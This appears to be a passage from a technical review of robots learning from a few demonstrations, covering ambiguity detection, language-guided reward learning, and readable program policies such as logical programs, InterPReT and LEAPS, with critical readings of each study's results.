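The worker will rearrange the bowls only if they realise that the recordings are ambiguous. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot detect the ambiguity instead. In their example, someone shows a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table. They keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. These demonstrations don't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

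Their model of the demonstrator shows why the recordings can't settle this. The probability of a path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the path. A person who cares a lot but pays no attention produces the same recordings as a person who doesn't care at all.

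The robot simulates demonstrators who pay attention to a feature, and looks for features that varied more between the real recordings than these simulated demonstrators would allow. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then uses a fixed template to say which feature it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It gives that feature more weight when it learns from the new demonstrations.

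In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the right reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tried three kinds of request with 12 people and a real arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it showed people what it had learned by carrying out the task. Watching the robot therefore helped people no more than getting no guidance, even though they knew all four goals in advance. The effects are small. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study doesn't test whether the robot can find that feature in real people's demonstrations.

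This method would probably not help with the worker's bowls. It treats features that vary as unclear and assumes the demonstrator cared about features that stay the same. Colour, position and size were all constant across the two recordings, so the robot would most likely conclude that all three mattered and ask nothing.

Combining the recordings with a spoken instruction is more promising here. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the instruction and a description of the scene, and prompted it to list which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. They then trained a reward network with an extra loss,

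$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the scene with that number randomly changed. If the worker says "the blue one", position and size are irrelevant, and training penalises the network whenever changing them changes the reward. The network thus goes through something like the bowl-swapping test during training.

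The demonstration can also clarify the instruction. If someone says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to infer what the person was avoiding. Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. A person can read the list of relevant numbers and correct it before training starts. But the extra loss only penalizes the network for using the other numbers and doesn't prevent it from doing so, so it would still be worth swapping the bowls after training.

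Here the language model's common sense is now part of the prior, so an explanation would need to include the list the model produced. Asking the worker directly would depend less on that common sense. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) has a robot ask one short question about the visual attribute that best separates the candidate objects, while considering how easily a person can answer. The paper deals with ambiguous instructions rather than ambiguous demonstrations, but a robot could reasonably ask "Does the colour matter?" in both cases.

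### Adding a glass to the table

In *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations*, Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2019) changed scenes systematically to find out which rules a model had learned. People guided a robot arm holding a pepper shaker from one corner of a table to the opposite one, past bowls, plates, cutlery and glasses. The researchers assigned each person to one of three types. Careful users avoided every object, normal users avoided only cups and glasses, and aggressive users took the shortest path regardless of what was in the way.

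For each type, the training data had 20 scenes with ten paths in each, or 200 paths. Each path was labeled as following or breaking that type's rule, and the demonstrators deliberately included some of the latter. A network compressed a photograph of the table into 15 numbers. Two more numbers described the path by giving the position of a single point that bends a curve between the fixed start and end. This keeps the model small, but such a curve bends only one way, so it can't weave between two glasses. A classifier used all 17 numbers to predict whether a user of a given type would accept the path.

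The predictions were 72% accurate with one training path per scene and 99% accurate with nine. Angelov and colleagues summarise this as identifying the correct user type in 99% of cases, but the test they describe measures whether the model classifies paths correctly when the user type is already known.

They then added an object to the photograph at a random position and measured how likely the model was to accept a random path:

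| Object added | Careful users | Normal users | Aggressive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Bowl | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Plate | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Cutlery | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Glass | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The column for normal users is the most convincing because adding a bowl, a plate or cutlery made almost no difference, so the drop for a glass can't be a reaction to just any change in the picture. The column for careful users lacks this control. Their model may have learned to avoid objects, or it may reject more paths whenever the table looks fuller. Adding a flat paper napkin would help distinguish these explanations. A model that ignored its input and accepted every path would produce the same column for aggressive users.

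Because the model is differentiable, it can also be used to correct paths that break a user type's rule. Angelov and colleagues adjusted such paths over 30 gradient steps, in scenes with objects that were not in the training data. The corrected paths were acceptable 75% of the time for careful users and 95% for normal ones.

### From "avoid glasses" to a distance

Knowing that glasses matter doesn't tell a robot how far away to stay. In their 2020 extension, Angelov and colleagues wrote a rule with the distances left blank and used a constraint solver to fill them in. The rule forbids the arm from coming within a minimum distance of any object. Around each object there is also a wider zone in which the path collects a penalty, and the total penalty has to stay below a limit. (As printed, the penalty inside this zone grows as the arm moves away from the object, which seems backwards.)

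They tested this on a different task, moving a drill across a workbench in a two-dimensional simulation with two objects. The solver looked for the smallest and the largest distances that fitted each person's accepted and rejected paths. The results, in pixels, were:

| Participant | Minimum distance from any object | Edge of the zone around object 1 | Edge of the zone around object 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
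| 1 | 36–59 | 37–135 | 37–159 |
| 2 | 37–45 | 38–145 | 38–145 |
| 3 | 48–52 | 49–152 | 49–152 |

These ranges show how many rules still fit. The demonstrations determine the minimum distance fairly well, especially for participant 3, but not the wider zones. For participant 1, any edge between 37 and 159 pixels from object 2 could be consistent with the demonstrations. The ranges also indicate what to demonstrate next. Angelov and colleagues found that accepted paths help determine the upper limit of a range and rejected paths the lower limit. For example, an accepted path that passes 60 pixels from an object shows that the required distance can't be 100.

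### Whether the method suits a few-shot learner

The approach requires far more than two recordings from the demonstrator. Even the 72% result used 20 labelled paths per user type, and the 99% result used 180, some of them deliberately bad. Few people would want to show a kitchen robot dozens of wrong ways to carry an object.

It also needs a list of objects and a way of recognising them. The researchers can discover that glasses matter because "glass" is on the list, but they would never discover that a user avoids wet patches, which are not. Adding whole objects also leaves some ambiguity. If the model reacts to a glass, the cause could be its height, transparency or roundness, and a separate test would have to vary each of these. Angelov and colleagues could not realistically remove objects from their photographs, so they tested only additions.

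The biggest limitation is that a learned model stands in for the person, so the figures for normal users apply to people only if the model is right about scenes with an extra glass. High accuracy on ordinary scenes makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, for the same reason that success in similar scenes couldn't distinguish between the bowl rules. Here we know the right answer because the researchers had told the normal users to avoid cups. An engineer could show real users a few of the altered scenes and check whether they agreed with the model.

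If we only want to know what the robot has learned, the stand-in isn't a problem, because the model is then what we are trying to understand. Changing the scene doesn't depend on the 200 labelled paths either. An engineer could show a TecNet two recordings, edit the bowls in its camera image, and see whether the predicted movement changed. This would take minutes and no new training, but the engineer would have to think of varying the right feature.

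### A demonstration as a list of steps

Translating the demonstrations into words can also expose the ambiguity. In *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019) first taught a network pairs of opposites such as left and right, in front and behind, and on and off. The training data were 6,000 computer-generated scenes of four objects, with about 40% of the relationships unlabeled. Each pair has its own axis in the network's internal vector, so a person can look up where an object lies between "left" and "right".

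The method tracks these numbers from frame to frame in a demonstration. It records which object is moving and notes a step whenever a word changes, so a recording becomes a plan such as "behind, then right, then in front". A single recording may include steps the person didn't intend. For example, an object moving from left to right might pass behind another one. If it passes in front in a second recording, the method drops both detours because it keeps only the steps that appear in every demonstration.

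If the object passed behind both times, "behind" stays in the plan. This is the same ambiguity as with the blue bowl on the left, but here the worker can see the unwanted step and point it out. The plans became more accurate with more demonstrations, up to eight per task, but some never matched the correct plan, partly because objects hid each other from the camera. The full model detected which object was moving with 91% accuracy for movements between above and below, but only 56% for movements in and out of a tray, where 90% of the training examples had no label.

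A plan in words can suggest that the robot has worked out more than it has. One real-robot task was to put a yellow cube in a purple bowl. The plan "yellow cube in purple bowl" contains the word "purple" because the system labels objects by colour, so the wording doesn't show that colour matters to the task. The plan would read the same if the person had meant the nearest bowl.

A label from the demonstrator is better evidence of what they meant. In a later study, Hristov and Ramamoorthy collected 100 demonstrations of a robot pressing a sponge on a table, each with a single label such as "soft", "slow" or "left". A press can be soft, slow and short at once, so the recording alone wouldn't show which of these the person was demonstrating. The person can make this clear by saying "this is how you press softly", and our worker could do the same by saying "blue" while recording the apple.

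## Policies that people can read and edit

Swapping the bowls or adding a glass to the table helps people work out a robot's rule from its behaviour. If the policy is a short program, they may be able to read the rule directly and change any line they disagree with. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2020) learned such programs from five or fewer demonstrations, although only for games played on a grid.

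### Small tests joined by logic

Each cell of the grid holds one of a few values, such as "empty" or "matchstick", and an action is a click on one cell. The policy picks at random from the cells it permits the player to click. If it permits none, it clicks anywhere.

The policy relies on *feature detectors*, small programs that return true or false for a possible click. Silver and colleagues wrote a language of five operations for them. A detector starts either at the clicked cell or at some cell with a given value. It can then check what the cell contains, move a set distance before checking, or scan in one direction to determine which of two conditions it meets first.

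Logic combines the detectors into a policy, for example

$$h(s,a) = (f_1 \wedge f_2) \vee (f_3 \wedge \neg f_4),$$

where $h$ is true if the policy permits action $a$ in state $s$. Each bracket is a *clause*, and a click needs only one true clause.

One of the games is Nim, in which two players take matchsticks from two piles and whoever takes the last one wins. Clicking a matchstick removes it and everything above it. The winning tactic is to leave the piles level, so with five matchsticks on the left and three on the right, the player should click the fourth on the left. A clause for this tactic could require that the clicked cell holds a matchstick, that the cell to its right is empty, and that the cell diagonally below to the right is not empty. The third matchstick fails because the cell to its right is occupied, and the fifth fails because the cell diagonally below to the right is empty.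 A mirrored clause covers a taller right-hand pile.

For a clause that the method actually learned, Silver and colleagues give one from Stop the Fall. In this game, a green button makes a parachutist drop, and the player first has to build a stack of blocks so that the parachutist doesn't land next to fire. The clause permits a click on a cell if:

- scanning upwards from it reaches the parachutist before any block
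- the cell is empty
- the cell above doesn't hold a block that the player added
- the cell is not the green button
- a fixed block is directly below.

Suppose a column has the parachutist at the top, then three empty cells, then the floor. Only the lowest empty cell has a fixed block below it, so the stack starts there. Other clauses add more blocks or press the button.

The third and fourth conditions are redundant, because an empty cell can't be a button and a block directly above would have stopped the scan. Reading the clause also reveals a possible mistake. It doesn't mention fire, so the policy may start building even when there is no fire to avoid. Silver and colleagues point this out and say the extra block would be harmless. They saw no unnecessary actions in their tests.

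### A prior that an engineer can look up

Many formulas will fit a few demonstrations, so the method needs a prior to choose between them. It uses a *probabilistic grammar*, a table that gives a probability to every choice made in writing a detector. The product of these probabilities is the detector's probability, and the product over all the detectors in a policy is the policy's prior weight. Longer formulas involve more choices, so they start with less weight.

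We can use this table to work out what the method would make of the ambiguous bowl recordings. Suppose the counter is a single row of cells, and a cell can be empty, an apple, a red bowl, a blue bowl or off the grid. In both recordings, the worker clicks a blue bowl in the leftmost cell. The detector "the clicked cell is a blue bowl" has a probability of

$$0.5\times 0.5\times 0.5\times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.025.$$

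The factors are for starting at the clicked cell, not moving, checking a value instead of scanning, and choosing "blue bowl" from five values. The detector "the cell one step to the left is off the grid" also has to specify a direction and a distance:

$$0.5\times 0.5\times(0.25\times 0.5\times 0.99)\times 0.5\times\tfrac{1}{5} \approx 0.0031.$$

Each detector permits only the click the worker made, so the recordings don't favour either. The prior favours colour by about eight to one.

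Unlike with a meta-trained network, an engineer can calculate this prior before anyone records a demonstration, and change the table if it gives the wrong preference. But the table doesn't represent what people usually mean. It favours colour over position only because position takes longer to write in this language.

The demonstrations can outweigh the prior fairly quickly. The likelihood of a policy $\pi$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the demonstrated actions,

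$$P(D\mid\pi) \propto \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\pi(a\mid s).$$

A policy that allows ten cells gives each a probability of 1/10. After three clicks, its likelihood is 1/1000 that of a policy that allows only the right cell each time. Under the same probabilities, adding a detector that looks one cell to the side divides the prior by about 320, so three clicks are enough to justify the extra condition.

If the demonstrator clicks a cell that a policy forbids, the demonstration has zero likelihood under that policy, so a single slip could rule out the right one. Silver and colleagues tested this with Nim demonstrations in which one move in five was random. When the method assumed no mistakes, it found no policy that fitted. Assuming a very small error rate worked well, even though the true rate was 20%. When the method assumed a high rate, it produced policies that were too simple and treated every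 move that was hard to explain as a mistake.

### How the method finds a formula

Trying every formula would take far too long. A good Nim policy needs about six detectors, and Silver and colleagues count more than 13.5 billion possible policies of that size or smaller.

The method searches through detectors instead of whole policies. It lists the detectors from most to least probable and runs them on the demonstrations. The player's clicks are positive examples, and all other possible clicks are negative ones. Some negative labels are wrong because two moves can be equally good, but these are usually a small fraction. A standard decision-tree learner then combines the detectors into a formula that separates the two groups. The method scores this formula by its prior and likelihood, adds more detectors and repeats the process.

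For Nim, this took about a second on a laptop, while a search over whole policies had not found a winning one after six hours.

The method keeps the 25 best policies and chooses the action with the highest weighted average probability across them. Someone who reads only the top policy's formula therefore sees only part of what determines the agent's actions. An engineer could use the top policy alone, but Silver and colleagues say this performs slightly worse.

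### Six games and the claim about data

Each game had 11 demonstrations for training and nine new boards for testing, often of a different size. The table gives the number of demonstrations in the paper's example of each game. The last two columns describe the best policy learned from all 11 demonstrations.

| Game | Winning tactic | Demonstrations | Detectors | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
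| Nim | Level the piles | 2 | 11 | 32 |
| Checkmate Tactic | Move the queen between the two kings | 5 | 23 | 60 |
| Chase | Trap a rabbit in a corner, then catch it | 4 | 97 | 244 |
| Stop the Fall | Build a stack, then press the button | 3 | 17 | 50 |
| Reach for the Star | Build stairs and climb them | 5 | 34 | 151 |
| Fence In | Complete a fence around a sheep | 1 | 9 | 40 |

The policy won on all the test boards in every example except Fence In, where a single demonstration was enough for many new boards. These examples show only that some sets of five demonstrations can be enough. The researchers tried ten sets of each size and reported the best result as well as the average, since an expert teacher might pick the most useful demonstrations.

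They compared the method with a search over whole policies and with three neural networks trained by behavioural cloning: a single small filter, a fully convolutional network and an ordinary convolutional network. The ordinary network won all the training games but did badly on new boards.

The claim that the method is 20 to 1,000 times more data-efficient comes from only two of the games. To win on every test board, the fully convolutional network needed 100 demonstrations of Nim and 500 of Checkmate Tactic, while the ordinary network needed 1,000 and 5,000 respectively. The figures 20 and 1,000 are the smallest and largest of these numbers divided by five.

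All of these networks started from scratch, whereas the programs started from a language designed for grid games. A fairer comparison for few-shot learning would be a network meta-trained on other grid games, which Silver and colleagues didn't test. To check whether the language alone explains the result, they gave a neural network the outputs of the first 10,000 detectors. That network won on every Nim board but on none of the Chase or Stop the Fall boards, so the logic and the prior also help.

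The language still contributes a lot, because people solved part of the problem when they designed it, as they did with the frames in Tanwani and colleagues' statistical model. They built in the assumptions that the contents of nearby cells matter, that looking along a line is useful, and that the same test applies anywhere on the board.

Camera images are harder because their pixels don't come with labels such as "bowl". Silver and colleagues tried the Atari game Breakout, treating each of the 33,600 pixels as a cell with one of 15 values. They had to list 120,000 detectors instead of 10,000, even after restricting them to the four values that involve the colours of the ball and paddle. They expected to need about five million without this restriction. After learning from one 500-frame demonstration, the policy matched the demonstrator's score over the same length of time in all ten tests.

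In Breakout, the ball always has exactly the same colours. A blue bowl in a kitchen contains thousands of shades of blue, and the distance in pixels from its rim to its centre changes whenever the camera moves, so a detector that looks for one exact value at a fixed distance would almost never work. A robot would first need a vision system to turn the picture into labelled objects.

### Policy code written by a language model

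A language model can write the program instead, so nobody has to design a small language and search through its programs. The agent in *Encore* did this with demonstrations in its input, but in *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) the user's instructions determine the program's structure and the demonstrations set its numbers.

Suppose a user teaching a simulated racing car says "keep a steady speed". The language model, GPT-5 mini, might write a policy that subtracts the current speed from a desired speed and multiplies the difference by a small number to set the accelerator. With a desired speed of 60, a current speed of 40 and a multiplier of 0.01, the accelerator is set to 0.2. The desired speed and the multiplier are weights. The language model guesses their initial values, and behavioural cloning then adjusts them to match the user's driving.

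Before writing the code, the model lists the variables, describes the policy in a paragraph of English, and plans how the variables connect. The user can read the paragraph, watch the car drive, and add or remove instructions and demonstrations. A new instruction makes the model rewrite the program, while a new demonstration only retrains the weights.

This arrangement limits what instructions can do. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the program learns that "fast" means that slow speed. Zhu and colleagues note that the program can't follow an instruction such as "go faster than my demonstrations".

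Their closest comparison is a 2025 system by Kim and colleagues, which also generates the symbolic part of a policy from instructions and learns particular numbers from demonstrations. Both systems get from language much of the information that they would otherwise need extra examples to learn.

### What 34 people taught a racing car

Zhu and colleagues tested InterPReT with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Half the participants gave instructions and demonstrations. The other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could test their car as often as they liked and decide when to stop. They could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on how well the car drove. The researchers excluded one other participant, whose car was slower than one that only steered left.

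The InterPReT group used an average of 5,455 "demonstrations", compared with 9,699 for the other group. These must be recorded time steps, not separate drives. At the simulator's 25 steps per second, the InterPReT group recorded about three and a half minutes of driving and the other group about six and a half. This is not much data, but people could record as much as they wanted, so the study didn't test learning from a small, fixed number of examples.

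The two groups' cars performed similarly on the training track. Zhu and colleagues then tested them in less familiar conditions. The table gives InterPReT's advantage in average speed, on a scale where both groups' cars scored about 50 on the training track:

| Test | Advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training track, ordinary start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
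| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, random errors in the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The first interval can be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The other three results are statistically significant, but the intervals are wide and some nearly reach zero.

This is reasonable evidence that InterPReT makes policies more robust, probably because its programs use only a few relevant variables and so are less likely to pick up an accidental pattern like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example. The user's instructions mattered too. A program that the language model wrote without the instructions did worse in every condition, even though it was trained on the same demonstrations. A version that kept the instructions but replaced most of the program's structure with an ordinary network also did worse.

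None of this required participants to understand the policy, since someone who never read the English summary would have had the same robust car. The study didn't test whether people could predict what the car would do, find a fault in the program or explain a crash. One result suggests that their understanding was limited. Both groups had similar expectations for unseen tracks (4.5 against 3.9, with no significant difference), so the people using InterPReT didn't foresee its main advantage.

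More encouragingly, some participants used terms from the summary in their next instruction. According to one summary, the car's target speed was 25 near a sharp corner, where a variable called "border" was 1, and 85 when no corner was near. The user then asked for maximum speed when border was below 0.4, and the new program contained exactly that condition. This person had evidently understood enough to make a precise correction without reading any code. However, Zhu and colleagues don't report how many participants used the summaries this way.

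The summary could also mislead people. The language model writes it before training, so it describes the structure and some of the constants, but not the final weights. If the summary mentions slowing down for bends but the demonstrator never slows down for them, training could reduce the weight on that behavior to almost nothing without changing the summary. An engineer could check the trained program, but most of these participants couldn't.

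### Editing a program by hand

A more direct test of readable policies is to give people a faulty one and see whether they can fix it. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* with LEAPS, a method that writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS trains on 35,000 randomly generated programs, then searches for a program that earns a high reward on the task. It uses no demonstrations and is not a few-shot method.

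The researchers took programs that did only moderately well on three tasks and asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve them. The editors could change either three or five statements. The rewards, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Task | Original program | Three edits | Five edits | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a marker wherever there is one | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
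| Collect a marker from each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Collect a marker from every cell | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Trivedi and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. The corner task raises these averages a lot, because its low starting reward makes the percentages very large. The average reward rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, increases of about 61% and 78%. On the last task, five edits brought the program almost level with the neural network, which had been twice as good before the edits.

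However, the editors could have improved the program by trial and error, even if they understood very little of it. Their screen showed the robot carrying out the current version and the reward it earned, so they could make a change, see whether the reward went up and try again. To separate the effect of reading the program from that of trial and error, the researchers could have hidden the reward, or let a computer try random edits with the same feedback. The experiment was also small. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but its acknowledgements thank three people for taking part.

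In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) edited a policy without this kind of trial and error, although they had designed the system themselves. The method trains a neural network whose units behave roughly like "and" and "or", then rounds the weights to turn the network into a set of logical rules. The training uses reinforcement learning or copies another network, so it isn't few-shot either.

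In one task, the agent has to open three doors in a corridor and step onto a goal. Baugh and colleagues changed the ending so that the agent had to operate the goal, from the cell in front of it in one version and while standing on it in the other. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both versions. The researchers edited the rules for each version and converted them back into a network, which then finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

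This shows that a correction can be exact and need no new data, but not that a kitchen worker could make one. Making such a correction also requires usable rules, which 25 of the 32 training runs produced. Six of the others never learned to finish the corridor, and one gave rules that could choose two actions at once.

Silver and colleagues' programs are the ones here that learn a new task from a few demonstrations without instructions, but nobody tested whether people could edit them. Their Stop the Fall clause suggests that editing would take some care. An engineer could prevent the unnecessary block by adding the condition "there is fire somewhere on the board", which the language can express. The clause would then permit nothing when there is no fire. If no other clause permitted a click, the policy would click a random cell, which is worse than building a harmless block. The engineer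 would also need to check that the clause for the green button allows the player to press it straight away. If the method still averages 25 policies, the engineer would have to change or remove the other 24 as well.

### Long programs

Lipton's point that long rule lists can be hard to read applies to some of these policies. The policy for Chase has 97 detectors and 244 operations, although the tactic can be described in one sentence. A person could check any one detector, but would struggle to track all the clauses that might permit a given click.

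Some of this length is avoidable. The policy that Silver and colleagues learned for Nim has 11 detectors, though six are enough. They attribute redundant conditions like those in the Stop the Fall clause to the decision-tree learner, and suggest removing them after training. LEAPS can also produce repetitive programs. Its program for adding markers repeats almost the same few lines several times, which makes it long but not hard to follow.

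The policy that Baugh and colleagues extracted for blackjack is a worse case. The player sees only the total of their hand, the dealer's card and whether they have a usable ace, and chooses between taking a card and stopping. The extracted program has 37 ordinary rules and 201 more that give probabilities. Each probabilistic rule in the printed examples lists the status of all 37 ordinary ones. If the others do the same, the whole set contains more than 7,000 conditions. A table with one entry for each possible situation would be easier to read than these logical rules, because it would have only a few hundred entries and anyone could look up a hand in it.

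The rules also play slightly worse than the network they came from, winning 40.8% of games compared with 42.2%. Baugh and colleagues attribute this to rounding the weights. The full set of 238 rules is therefore an imperfect description of the original network.

Length seems less of a problem for the kitchen arm, where the program might be "find the blue bowl, move above it, open the gripper". The program would grow as the worker added exceptions for full bowls, wet bowls and bowls that someone is holding. But the worker may only need to find the line about bowl colour, so clear names and separate parts probably matter more than total length.

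### Perception under the program

Readable rules usually depend on perception models that nobody can interpret, as in Burke and colleagues' robot. All the main experiments in this section avoided most of this problem by providing information that such models would otherwise have to extract. Silver and colleagues' games supplied labelled cells, LEAPS received answers to five questions such as "is the way ahead clear?", and InterPReT received the car's speed and the position of the road. Zhu and colleagues say that a physical robot would first need other models to detect lanes and objects.

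In Baugh and colleagues' corridor agent, a learned encoder turns the nine cells in front of the agent into true-or-false features, which the policy takes as inputs. After editing, one of the policies had only four rules, including "turn right if a_5 and a_8" and "operate if a_3". To understand these rules, a person has to know what features such as a_5 mean. Baugh and colleagues recover a possible definition of each feature from the contents of the cells. This works for nine cells with a few possible contents, but it would be much harder for a photograph.

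Naming the features in advance is better, but a feature may not match its name. Suppose the bowl robot's program looks for an object labelled "blue bowl", and a vision network gives that label to a purple bowl under the evening lights. The robot then puts the apple in the wrong bowl, even though its program is correct and easy to read.

Even so, the program makes this mistake easier to find. An engineer can record the labels, see "blue bowl" next to a picture of a purple one, and conclude that the fault is in the vision network. If one network had mapped the camera image straight to movements, the engineer would see only the arm going to the wrong place and couldn't easily tell a perception error from a misunderstood task. The worker could correct the label for that evening, or change the program to use the bowl nearest the kettle. Neither fix would explain why the network labeled a purple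 bowl blue, and preventing the same mistake with other bowls would probably still require retraining the network.
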